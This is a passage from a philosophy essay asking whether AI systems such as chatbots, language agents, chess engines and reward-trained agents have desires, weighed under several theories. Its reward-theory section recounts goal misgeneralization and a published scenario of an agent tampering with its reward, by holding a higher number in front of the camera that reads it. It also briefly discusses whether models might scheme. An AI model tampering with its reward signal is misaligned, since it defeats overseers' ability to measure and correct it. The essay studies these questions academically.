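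These utilities differ from the ones that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gave Nora, which came from the risks she would take to get one drink rather than another. Thurstone's come from how consistently the chooser picks one thing over another, and someone can be consistent about a difference she hardly cares about. Most people would always take five pounds and a penny over five pounds, though few would cross the road for the penny. Zhou and Ackerman also set the average utility in each group of outcomes at zero, so a negative number means only that the outcome scored below its group's average. The −2.17 for saving one jellyfish doesn't show that the model thinks saving it is bad, and the model may even choose it over nothing.

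### Whether models work for what they choose

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work for the outcomes they preferred. They had each model write persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The prompts in each pair differed only in the outcome, with one taken from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing which outcome went with which piece, and the majority decided. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties.

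Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models could write better at all. They compared prompts with and without a strong plea to try hard, and prompts that called the model "world-class" with prompts that called it "skilled". In another comparison, winning would lead to something harmful. The table gives the percentage of contests, excluding ties, won by the piece written under the first of the two conditions.

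| Conditions compared | Essays | Abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome v. less preferred outcome | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Preferred outcome v. funding for a children's hospital | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Plea to try hard v. no plea | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" v. "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
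| Harmful outcome v. no outcome mentioned | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

Offering a model what it preferred made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The one-sentence plea to try hard clearly helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It lengthened failure reports by about 66 words on average, while offering a preferred outcome added fewer than two. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result. An effect of two or three percentage points could still exist. In the tenth of pairs with the widest utility gaps, the preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time, but the rate did not rise steadily as the gap widened. Any such effect would be small compared with that of the plea.

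On the motivational theory, a model that wants a thousand people saved is disposed to do whatever it believes will help save them. These models chose that outcome over nearly everything else on the list. The prompt said that a better essay would make it more likely, and their response to the plea to try hard showed that they could write one, but they didn't. If they believed the prompt, they lacked the desire, and their choices in the questionnaire were not signs of it. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's choices and bids can rank the same two bets differently, but people at least try to win money that they say they would like.

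Perhaps the models did not believe that the promised consequences were real. There was no sponsor, and a model could have treated the whole competition as make-believe, as a person might if an examiner promised to save a thousand lives for a good essay. The prompts also told the models to concentrate on the task and not to mention the sponsor. The results for harmful outcomes count against this explanation, because a model that ignored the sponsor should have ignored harmful promises too. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Such training could make a model write worse whenever harmful text is nearby, whatever it believes about the consequences, much as a mere thought affected the tennis player's serve.

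Zhou and Ackerman treat the harmful outcomes, like the pleas and the flattery, as outside cues that affect quality. But a harmful outcome depends on the model's success just as a preferred one does. If the models did write worse to prevent the harm, then some outcomes do motivate them, and the experiment shows only that we can't tell which ones from the fitted utilities. That would be a smaller result than showing that the models have no desires, but still a useful one, because the utilities are what people have worried about.

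A preference can affect what a model does without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman report that Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Tagliabue and Dung's models went to the rooms they said they liked. In these cases, the model gets or grants the preferred thing just by choosing it, whereas in the writing competition it had to work at something else first. The hungry rats behaved a little like this, since they readily opened the flap to the food but pressed the lever slowly, though nobody has shown that the causes are alike. On the motivational theory, a state that affects only the last step, when the thing can be had just by choosing it, is at best a very limited desire.

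So Zhou and Ackerman's suggestion that seemingly misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern" needs a qualification. Suppose a charity asks a model which of two countries should get its medicine. If the model favours people of one nationality, its answer does harm whether or not it would also have written a better essay for their sake. The suggestion is more reassuring about a model that might scheme over a long period to get what it prefers, because scheming takes effort. But Zhou and Ackerman did not test models acting on their own over long periods, or the most capable models available in 2026.

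Zhou and Ackerman change what they mean by "desire" within the same discussion. They begin by asking whether models have preferences that shape their behaviour, "goals and desires, as we would call them in humans". This is the motivational sense, which their experiment is suited to test. They conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate. They then add that in humans such preferences would also bring pleasant or unpleasant experiences along with the motivated behaviour, and that one might suppose the models lack these too.

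This last step needs the hedonic theory, or at least the assumption that feeling and motivation go together in a language model as they usually do in us. The two did not go together in the rats without dopamine, in Barbara or, if they are possible, in the Weather Watchers. A Weather Watcher asked to choose between sun and rain would choose sun every time, but a promise of sunshine could not lead it to write better essays, because it cannot write. The models can write, so their indifference is more surprising, but it is still evidence only about motivation. To find out whether a model takes pleasure in the thought of a thousand people saved, a researcher would need a different test.

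On Gregory's evaluative theory, a model that chooses the rescue of a thousand people over the rescue of one wants the larger rescue more, if the choice shows that it believes there is more reason to bring it about. The model would then simply be unmotivated, like Sally, who wants to give up smoking and goes on smoking. But Sally is an exception, because people who see a strong reason to do something usually feel some pull towards it, and none of the seven models showed any pull on any of the four tasks. Gregory could say that a model has no reason to do anything about a sponsor it doesn't believe in. If that isn't the explanation, it is at least as likely that the choices show which answer the models have learned to give when asked which outcome is better.

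## Whether AI systems meet the conditions of each theory: the debate since 2022

A language model that only answers questions has few chances to pursue anything. It turns a prompt into text and keeps no record of the exchange unless another program stores one. Programmers can change this by putting the model inside a larger program that stores memories and goals and carries out the model's answers as actions. Philosophers call the result a language agent, and much of their recent debate about whether any machine already has desires concerns such systems.

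### The party planner

The standard example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character begins as a paragraph of English that gives its job, relationships and goals. As the character moves around the town, the program adds sentences describing whatever is nearby to the character's file of memories. The file soon becomes too long to use whole, so a language model rates how important each memory is and picks out the ones relevant to the present situation. From time to time, the model also draws general conclusions from the memories, for example about the character's values, and the program adds these to the file. The model then writes a plan for the day and revises it if something unexpected happens.

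One character's paragraph included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character went round the town inviting people, asked what they would like to do at the party, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this character has desires on nearly every leading theory. They think the best candidate for its desire for a party is the sentence in its file that says it desires one. They find the motivational theory easy to apply, because the character is disposed to act in ways that would bring about a successful party if the other sentences in the file were true, which is almost exactly Stalnaker's definition. The character also satisfies something like Scanlon's account, since the program uses the character's goals to determine which new observations deserve attention.

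The sentence counts as a desire only because of how the rest of the program uses it. Suppose the program reversed every goal before passing it to the model. The file would still contain the statement that the character wanted a party, but the character would go round the town persuading people to stay at home. A motivational theorist should then say that the character wants there to be no party.

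Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs and desires are inner representations. To qualify, a state must have a content, cause things, and mostly fit our everyday generalisations about the mind, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want. The sentences in the memory file meet these conditions, and the two philosophers remark that the agent's language of thought is English. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts believes what the notebook says. The program likewise consults the memory file whenever the character makes a plan, so anyone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers needs some reason to dismiss the file other than that it is written down, like a note on Nora's fridge.

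Lewis's functionalism gives the same result, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, because Park and colleagues designed the file to fit what everyone knows about belief and desire. But everyone also knows that people usually like the thought of what they want, and the program at most writes that the character is looking forward to the party. Lewis required only that a state do most of what we associate with desire, so the character may still have desires on his account. The case is weaker if we define desire by its role in a scientific theory of the *human* mind, because the program works so differently from a brain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that many philosophers find such definitions chauvinistic.

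They concede that on the hedonic theory the party planner has no desires if it feels nothing. They reply that they can conceive of an agent whose desires move it to act from duty without any pleasure, and that if aliens visited us, we could know that the aliens wanted things before we knew whether they were conscious. The duty example won't persuade Smithies, who denies that such an agent acts from a desire. The alien example is better, but our confidence that the aliens wanted things might depend on assuming that they had feelings.

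Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest elsewhere in the paper that a language agent could have pleasure without consciousness. Schroeder explains pleasure in terms of desire, and on his account a programmer might only need to add a step in which the model reviews how far each action has advanced the character's goals. This might help to show that the agent has well-being, their main topic, although Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026) that well-being still requires consciousness. The suggestion can't help a hedonic theorist decide whether the agent has desires, because Schroeder's account of pleasure already assumes that it does. A hedonic theorist would do better to follow Carruthers, who thinks that some pleasures are never felt, and look for a signal in the machine that evaluates outcomes as those pleasures do.

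A middle position extends Eric Schwitzgebel's view of belief to desire. On this view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, belief involves dispositions to act, to think and to have certain experiences, and a creature with only some of them is a borderline believer. If desire works the same way, the party planner is a borderline case of wanting its party, as a holistic theory would also suggest.

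### One model and twenty-five characters

If the party planner has desires because of what it does, we need to explain why a puppet or a character in a novel has none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answer, as reported in the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, is that a thing has mental states only if nobody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain everything a puppet does, and an author's explain everything a character does. No programmer had any opinion about whom the party planner should invite next, so it meets this condition.

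This answer leaves out the language model, which produces the decisions of all 25 characters, much as a novelist would. If the model has beliefs about what a sociable party planner would do next, perhaps the model is the author and the planner is only fiction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to a cerebral cortex, and they can reply that it is part of each agent, as Nora's cortex is part of Nora. But the 25 characters share one model, and no two people share a cortex. Still, the model works from one character's memories at a time, so the characters learn about one another only by meeting in the town, as people do. We can therefore tell whether the condition is met only if we already know whether the model has beliefs and desires of its own.

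In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They are confident only that language models have the representations. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a simpler program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity what was on each of the 64 squares. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the model had evidently learned to keep track of the board, even though nobody had described the board to it.

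Othello-GPT also shows how little representing a game has to do with wanting. The model represents the board but is not disposed to win, because it learned to continue a list of moves with legal ones, and nothing in this training favoured moves that helped a player win.

To decide whether ChatGPT has desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether its output is stable enough to be best explained by its promoting some goal. They find its behaviour in games suggestive of plans but say that the data are not decisive. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason for caution, since the orderly preferences they found made no reliable difference to how well models wrote. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast their approach with that of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. But a recorded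 announcement can also suggest that passengers use the rear doors, and we attribute that suggestion to the railway. A chatbot isn't merely relaying somebody else's suggestions, because what it suggests depends on what its user has just said. Still, this doesn't establish that it makes suggestions because it wants something, which is the question at issue.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models are so unlike the minds for which we developed the word "desire" that there is no fact of the matter about whether they have desires.

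### Goals without desires

In his PhilPeople abstract for *The agency in language agents*, Patrick Butlin writes that language agents are not obviously agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he concludes that many are. On his account, a system is an agent if it can get better at reaching its goals over several steps by learning from information about them, and if this explains what it does. A program that has only learned to label photographs is not an agent. A chatbot without further training is borderline. Training with human ratings strengthens the case for agency, but developers usually rate one reply at a time, so the chatbot learns what makes a good reply rather than how to steer a whole conversation. (Developers now also train models on long tasks, such as repairing software, and give the reward only at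 the end, which weakens this reservation.) The party planner is an agent, and so, more clearly, is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results when it tries again.

Butlin agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that the party planner represents its goal. According to the slides, he thinks this takes it a step closer to desire than animals or ordinary reward-trained programs, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. But the radio man's state also combines with his beliefs to produce action, so Butlin thinks desire requires more and proposes two further conditions.

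One condition is that the system must use the goal in practical reasoning. The process that chooses an action must have the job of finding one that serves the goal, so that choosing badly counts as a failure of that process. Producing an action that happens to serve the goal is not enough. However, a language model's original job was to predict the next word of a text. If the prompt describes a woman planning a party and the model continues the story in a likely way, it has done that job well even if the woman forgets to send the invitations. During training the model may also have acquired the job of finding what would achieve a stated goal, but this has to be tested by experiment.

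The other condition is that the system acquires and changes its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, according to Butlin, these processes include a reward signal common to all our desires, frustration that makes us revise conflicting desires, activities that strengthen or weaken our interest in them, and reflection on what we want. The party planner's goals come from a paragraph that Park and colleagues wrote, and although the model reflects on the character's memories, it doesn't revise the goals.

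The practical-reasoning condition has support that doesn't depend on intuitions about AI. The tennis player's belief about double-faulting causes double faults, but not through a process whose function is to produce them, so the condition correctly implies that the belief isn't a desire. Butlin's requirement also resembles Millikan's theory. It faces the same difficulty with a double of Nora assembled by lightning, unless the double's reasoning could acquire a function without any history.

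The case for the coherence condition is weaker. Shea's *Representation and Agency* supports Butlin's general idea, arguing independently that agents characteristically have mechanisms that make their representations cohere. But a hypnotist might give Nora a craving for pickled onions that has nothing to do with anything else she cares about. If she buys jars of them, enjoys them and plans her shopping around them, she surely wants them, even though she acquired the desire in the wrong way. Butlin can answer that she can still revise the desire, and that his condition covers how desires change as well as how they begin. But then a programmer could easily satisfy the condition by having the model review the party planner's goals every night, rewrite any that conflict and drop those that keep leading to failure. If that is enough, existing language agents are only a small step from having desires;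 otherwise, they lack something that the condition doesn't capture.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* presents a different obstacle to coherence, arguing that a system that works by predicting the next word is bound to have intransitive preferences when asked to choose. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to chocolate and chocolate to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with her original drink and less money. But people's preferences can also reverse, as Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and we don't conclude that people want nothing. The paper's result concerns ideal rationality, whereas Butlin requires only processes that *tend* to produce coherence.

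It is also unclear whether incoherence is the radio man's problem. Smithies and Weiss say that he isn't disposed to feel attracted to turning on radios. We can imagine him reviewing all his projects on New Year's Day, moving his other hobbies to Sundays to make room for the radios, and still feeling nothing. He would then come closer to meeting Butlin's conditions, but on the hedonic theory he would be no closer to wanting to turn on radios.

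Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have their own test for what Heathwood calls genuine attraction. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by working out how to achieve its basic goals, and not when a drug or a rote habit produces it. This gives an odd result for the radio man. If he works out that he can get at a radio in a locked room by borrowing a key, he counts as genuinely attracted to borrowing the key, but the test doesn't settle whether he is attracted to having the radio on. Similarly, the party planner's invitations follow sensibly from its goal, but the test doesn't settle whether it is attracted to the goal itself.

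*Desire homuncularism*, a talk that draws on Dennett's later work, argues that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. Dennett, whose early view Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite in their favour, came to think that a genuine mind must have parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. The party planner's goal isn't built out of anything simpler, and it would be just as easy to write in a goal of burning down the café. But the view needs an argument that this construction matters to what a desire *is*, since all human desires may be built this way only because evolution had to start with simple creatures.

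Butlin's chapter *Desire in AI*, in Gregory's forthcoming handbook, considers arguments for and against attributing desires to various AI systems. According to its abstract, such cases can also help us choose between sets of conditions for desire.

### What the training signal teaches, and to whom

Many AI systems learn from rewards, so the reward theory may seem to apply to them directly. Suppose that a neural network controls a delivery robot, and that at one fork in a corridor the chance of its turning left depends on a single number, *w*:

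P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

At first *w* is 0, so the chance is 0.5. When a parcel arrives in room 12, a separate scoring program gives a reward of 1, and when it doesn't, the reward is 0. After each trip, the training program adjusts *w*. If the robot turned left, it adds

(reward − average reward) × (1 − P(left)),

and if the robot turned right, it subtracts

(reward − average reward) × P(left).

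Suppose the average reward stays at 0.5. The robot turns left and delivers the parcel, so *w* rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of turning left rises to 0.56. On the next trip, it turns right and fails. The training program subtracts −0.5 × 0.56 = −0.28 from *w*, which raises *w* to 0.53 and the chance of turning left to 0.63. Success after turning left and failure after turning right have both made turning left more likely.

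On Schroeder's theory, the robot wants the parcel to be in room 12 if it represents the parcel as being there and this representation helps to drive the learning signal. The scoring program certainly contains such a representation. The network may also represent the parcel as being there, but erasing that representation would not change the rewards the scoring program issues. By contrast, when Juan learned to step back, his own perception of his partner's smile produced the signal. So whether the robot wants the parcel to be in room 12 depends on whether the scoring program is part of the robot.

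There is some case for counting the scoring program as part of the robot. Schroeder locates some human desires in the hypothalamus, which monitors blood sugar, even though the parts of the brain that plan a trip to the shop have no access to how it does so. The scoring program could be the robot's equivalent of the hypothalamus, but it could also be more like a dog trainer. When a trainer sees a dog sit and gives it a biscuit, the trainer's perception helps to drive the dog's learning, but we don't conclude that the dog wants to sit for its own sake. It wants the biscuit, because its own brain treats the taste as a reward. The robot receives nothing equivalent to the biscuit, since the training program changes its network directly. The trainer therefore seems the closer comparison, particularly as developers usually remove the scoring program when training ends. The same applies to chatbots,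 whose scorer is often a second network that developers have trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and which isn't there when someone uses the chatbot.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that a network trained with reward does not necessarily want reward. In the example, reward appears only in the formulas that change *w*, and the robot does not see or receive it. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the network comes to pursue reward only if some of those computations were about reward. Schroeder would agree that a creature does not want the signal itself. But he identifies a creature's desires by what triggers the signal, while on Turner's account we have to look at how the signal has changed the network.

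What a system is rewarded for can differ from what it acts to bring about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the program generally still ran to the right-hand end and often missed the coin. If we count the program that gave the rewards as part of the system, Schroeder's theory implies that the system wanted the coin. The motivational theory implies that it wanted to get to the end, which is surely what anyone watching would say.

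*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains such results with an imaginary agent named DEDRA, who has a store of desires and a demon that edits them. If DEDRA gives a situation 10 points of desire and the reward signal then gives it −5, the demon lowers the score. But the demon doesn't understand what her desires are about, so it may lower the score of whatever she is thinking of. On this view, desires are what reward changes, as on Pober's revised theory, and a desire can easily end up attached to the wrong thing.

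Turner's critics argue that a system that gets high rewards in many different tasks is particularly likely to end up pursuing reward, or something that always accompanies it, because the tasks have little else in common. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue along these lines in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on the number the camera sees. A clever enough agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. Unlike the robot in the corridor, this agent predicts its own reward and plans to get more of it. Butlin (2023) draws a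 similar line in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, crediting reward-trained systems in general with a minimal form of agency but saying that those that search ahead with a model of their surroundings can act for reasons. So Turner could be right about the robot, and Cohen and colleagues about a planner that has learned to predict its rewards. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out whether it represents reward.

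Most systems learn only during training. Once developers fix the weights, the adjustable numbers like *w*, no representation in the network can drive learning of this kind. The network is then like a person who has lost all the cells that produce the learning signal, and on Schroeder's theory such a person wants nothing. Suppose developers copy a network halfway through its training, put the copy to work in a warehouse and keep training the original. On its next trip, the original will turn left with the same probability as the copy, for the same reasons. If we count the scoring program as part of the original, Schroeder's theory implies that the original wants to deliver the parcel and the copy doesn't. A theorist of natural kinds can accept this, but it makes the theory a poor guide to what either machine will do.

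Pober's revision avoids this result for some machines. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned, by playing against itself, which moves to consider and what result to expect from each position. It keeps these expectations after training and uses them to choose its moves. If wanting something means that a reward system expects it to be rewarding, AlphaZero may still want to win. But Pober was writing about expectations that keep changing with experience. AlphaZero's expectations are fixed after training, so they arguably no longer make up a reward system.

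A chatbot with fixed weights can still learn within a conversation, and a language agent can write down what went wrong so that the model reads it next time. Reflexion works roughly this way. A reward theorist could call this reward-based learning, since a bad result makes the agent less likely to repeat what led to it. But a written note gives the model new information to reason from, whereas Schroeder's reward signal strengthens a connection regardless of what the creature thinks. Someone who reads "the oven is broken" in their diary and so doesn't bake has changed a belief. If we counted changes like this as reward-based learning, the reward theory would lose much of what distinguishes it from its rivals.

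### Saying that something is good

On the evaluative theory, we can't tell from a chatbot's words alone whether it wants something, because they may not express its own evaluation. If we ask a chatbot whether it would be good to save a thousand people, it says yes. But the same chatbot will write a speech for a miser who thinks that only money matters. To do this well, it must somehow keep track of what the miser values, as a novelist must, and a novelist doesn't have to agree with his characters.

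Perhaps a chatbot has beliefs about reasons when it isn't playing a character such as the miser. Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, and the assistant's opinions are more constant than the miser's, since they recur in conversations on all sorts of subjects. Gregory identifies desires with beliefs about reasons, so on his theory it matters whether the model believes what it says as the assistant. Methods like the Othello probe might help to settle this. A language agent could qualify more easily. If its file contains the sentence "A party would bring the town together", and this affects its plans, then on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view it believes that there is a reason to hold the party. On Gregory's theory it therefore wants to hold one, whether or not anyone has written "You desire a party" in the file.

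On the perceptual version of the theory, wanting something requires that it seem good to the agent, whatever the agent believes about it. A researcher could look for such an appearance in a language model by training a probe to read from its internal activity how good or bad it represents an outcome as being. She could then give the model convincing evidence that the outcome was bad. If the reading changed with the model's stated conclusion, it would behave like a belief, but if it stayed high after the model had changed its answer, and still steered the model's choices towards the outcome, it would behave like an appearance. She would have to make sure that the probe was not just detecting cheerful language, perhaps by testing it on a cheerfully worded account of a disaster. Even a positive result would leave open whether anything seemed good *to* the model, and many perceptual theorists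 may think that things can seem good only to a conscious being.

A chess engine raises a related problem. It gives each position a number and moves towards the highest. The number could represent the position as good, or it could be an instruction to go there, or only a forecast of how often such positions lead to a win. According to the PhilPeople abstract of Butlin's earlier article *Directive Content*, we don't know what makes a representation an instruction rather than a description of an action's value. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, or as to be obtained or avoided, and asks what features a state needs to represent things in these ways. Until someone answers that question, an evaluative theorist has no principled way to decide whether the engine's number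 represents a position as good.

Chatbots discuss goodness fluently but have shown little sign of being drawn to the things they call good, whereas the toddler Gloria is drawn to candy but can't say that it is good. A theorist who thinks Gloria has desires because she reaches for candy and enjoys it shouldn't think a chatbot has them merely because of what it says.

### Four systems and four theories

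The table covers a chess engine and a chatbot that have finished training and are in use, and a language agent like the party planner. The hedonic verdicts assume that none of these systems is conscious, which some philosophers would question. "Disputed" means that the verdict depends on a disagreement described above.

| System | Motivational theory | Hedonic theory | Reward theory | Evaluative theory |
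|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Disputed. It steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays, which So8res counts as a kind of wanting, but it does nothing to keep the game going if someone pulls the plug. | No. Its scores for positions guide its search but are not feelings. | Disputed. No on Schroeder's theory, because it isn't learning. Perhaps yes on Pober's, if it learned to expect wins. | Disputed. Its score for a position may be an evaluation, an instruction or a forecast. |
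| Agent under reinforcement training | Yes, if it changes its methods to suit new information, though its goal may not be what its developers rewarded. | Disputed. No, unless a learning signal can be a pleasure that nobody feels. | Disputed. Yes if the scoring program is part of the agent, and no if the agent is only the network. | Disputed. It may learn to expect reward from something without representing it as good. |
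| Chatbot with fixed weights | Disputed. It states orderly preferences, but they made no reliable difference to how well models wrote. | Disputed. No, unless some pleasures are unfelt and it has them. | No. Nothing now strengthens or weakens its habits. | Disputed. It says that things are good, but it also says so when playing a character. |
| Language agent | Yes. It acts on its stored beliefs to reach its stored goals. Butlin accepts this and denies that it is enough for desire. | Disputed. No, for the same reason as the chatbot. | Disputed. No, unless learning from its own notes counts as reward-based learning. | Disputed. Yes on Gregory's version, if its file contains beliefs about reasons. On the perceptual version, a stored sentence is not an appearance. |
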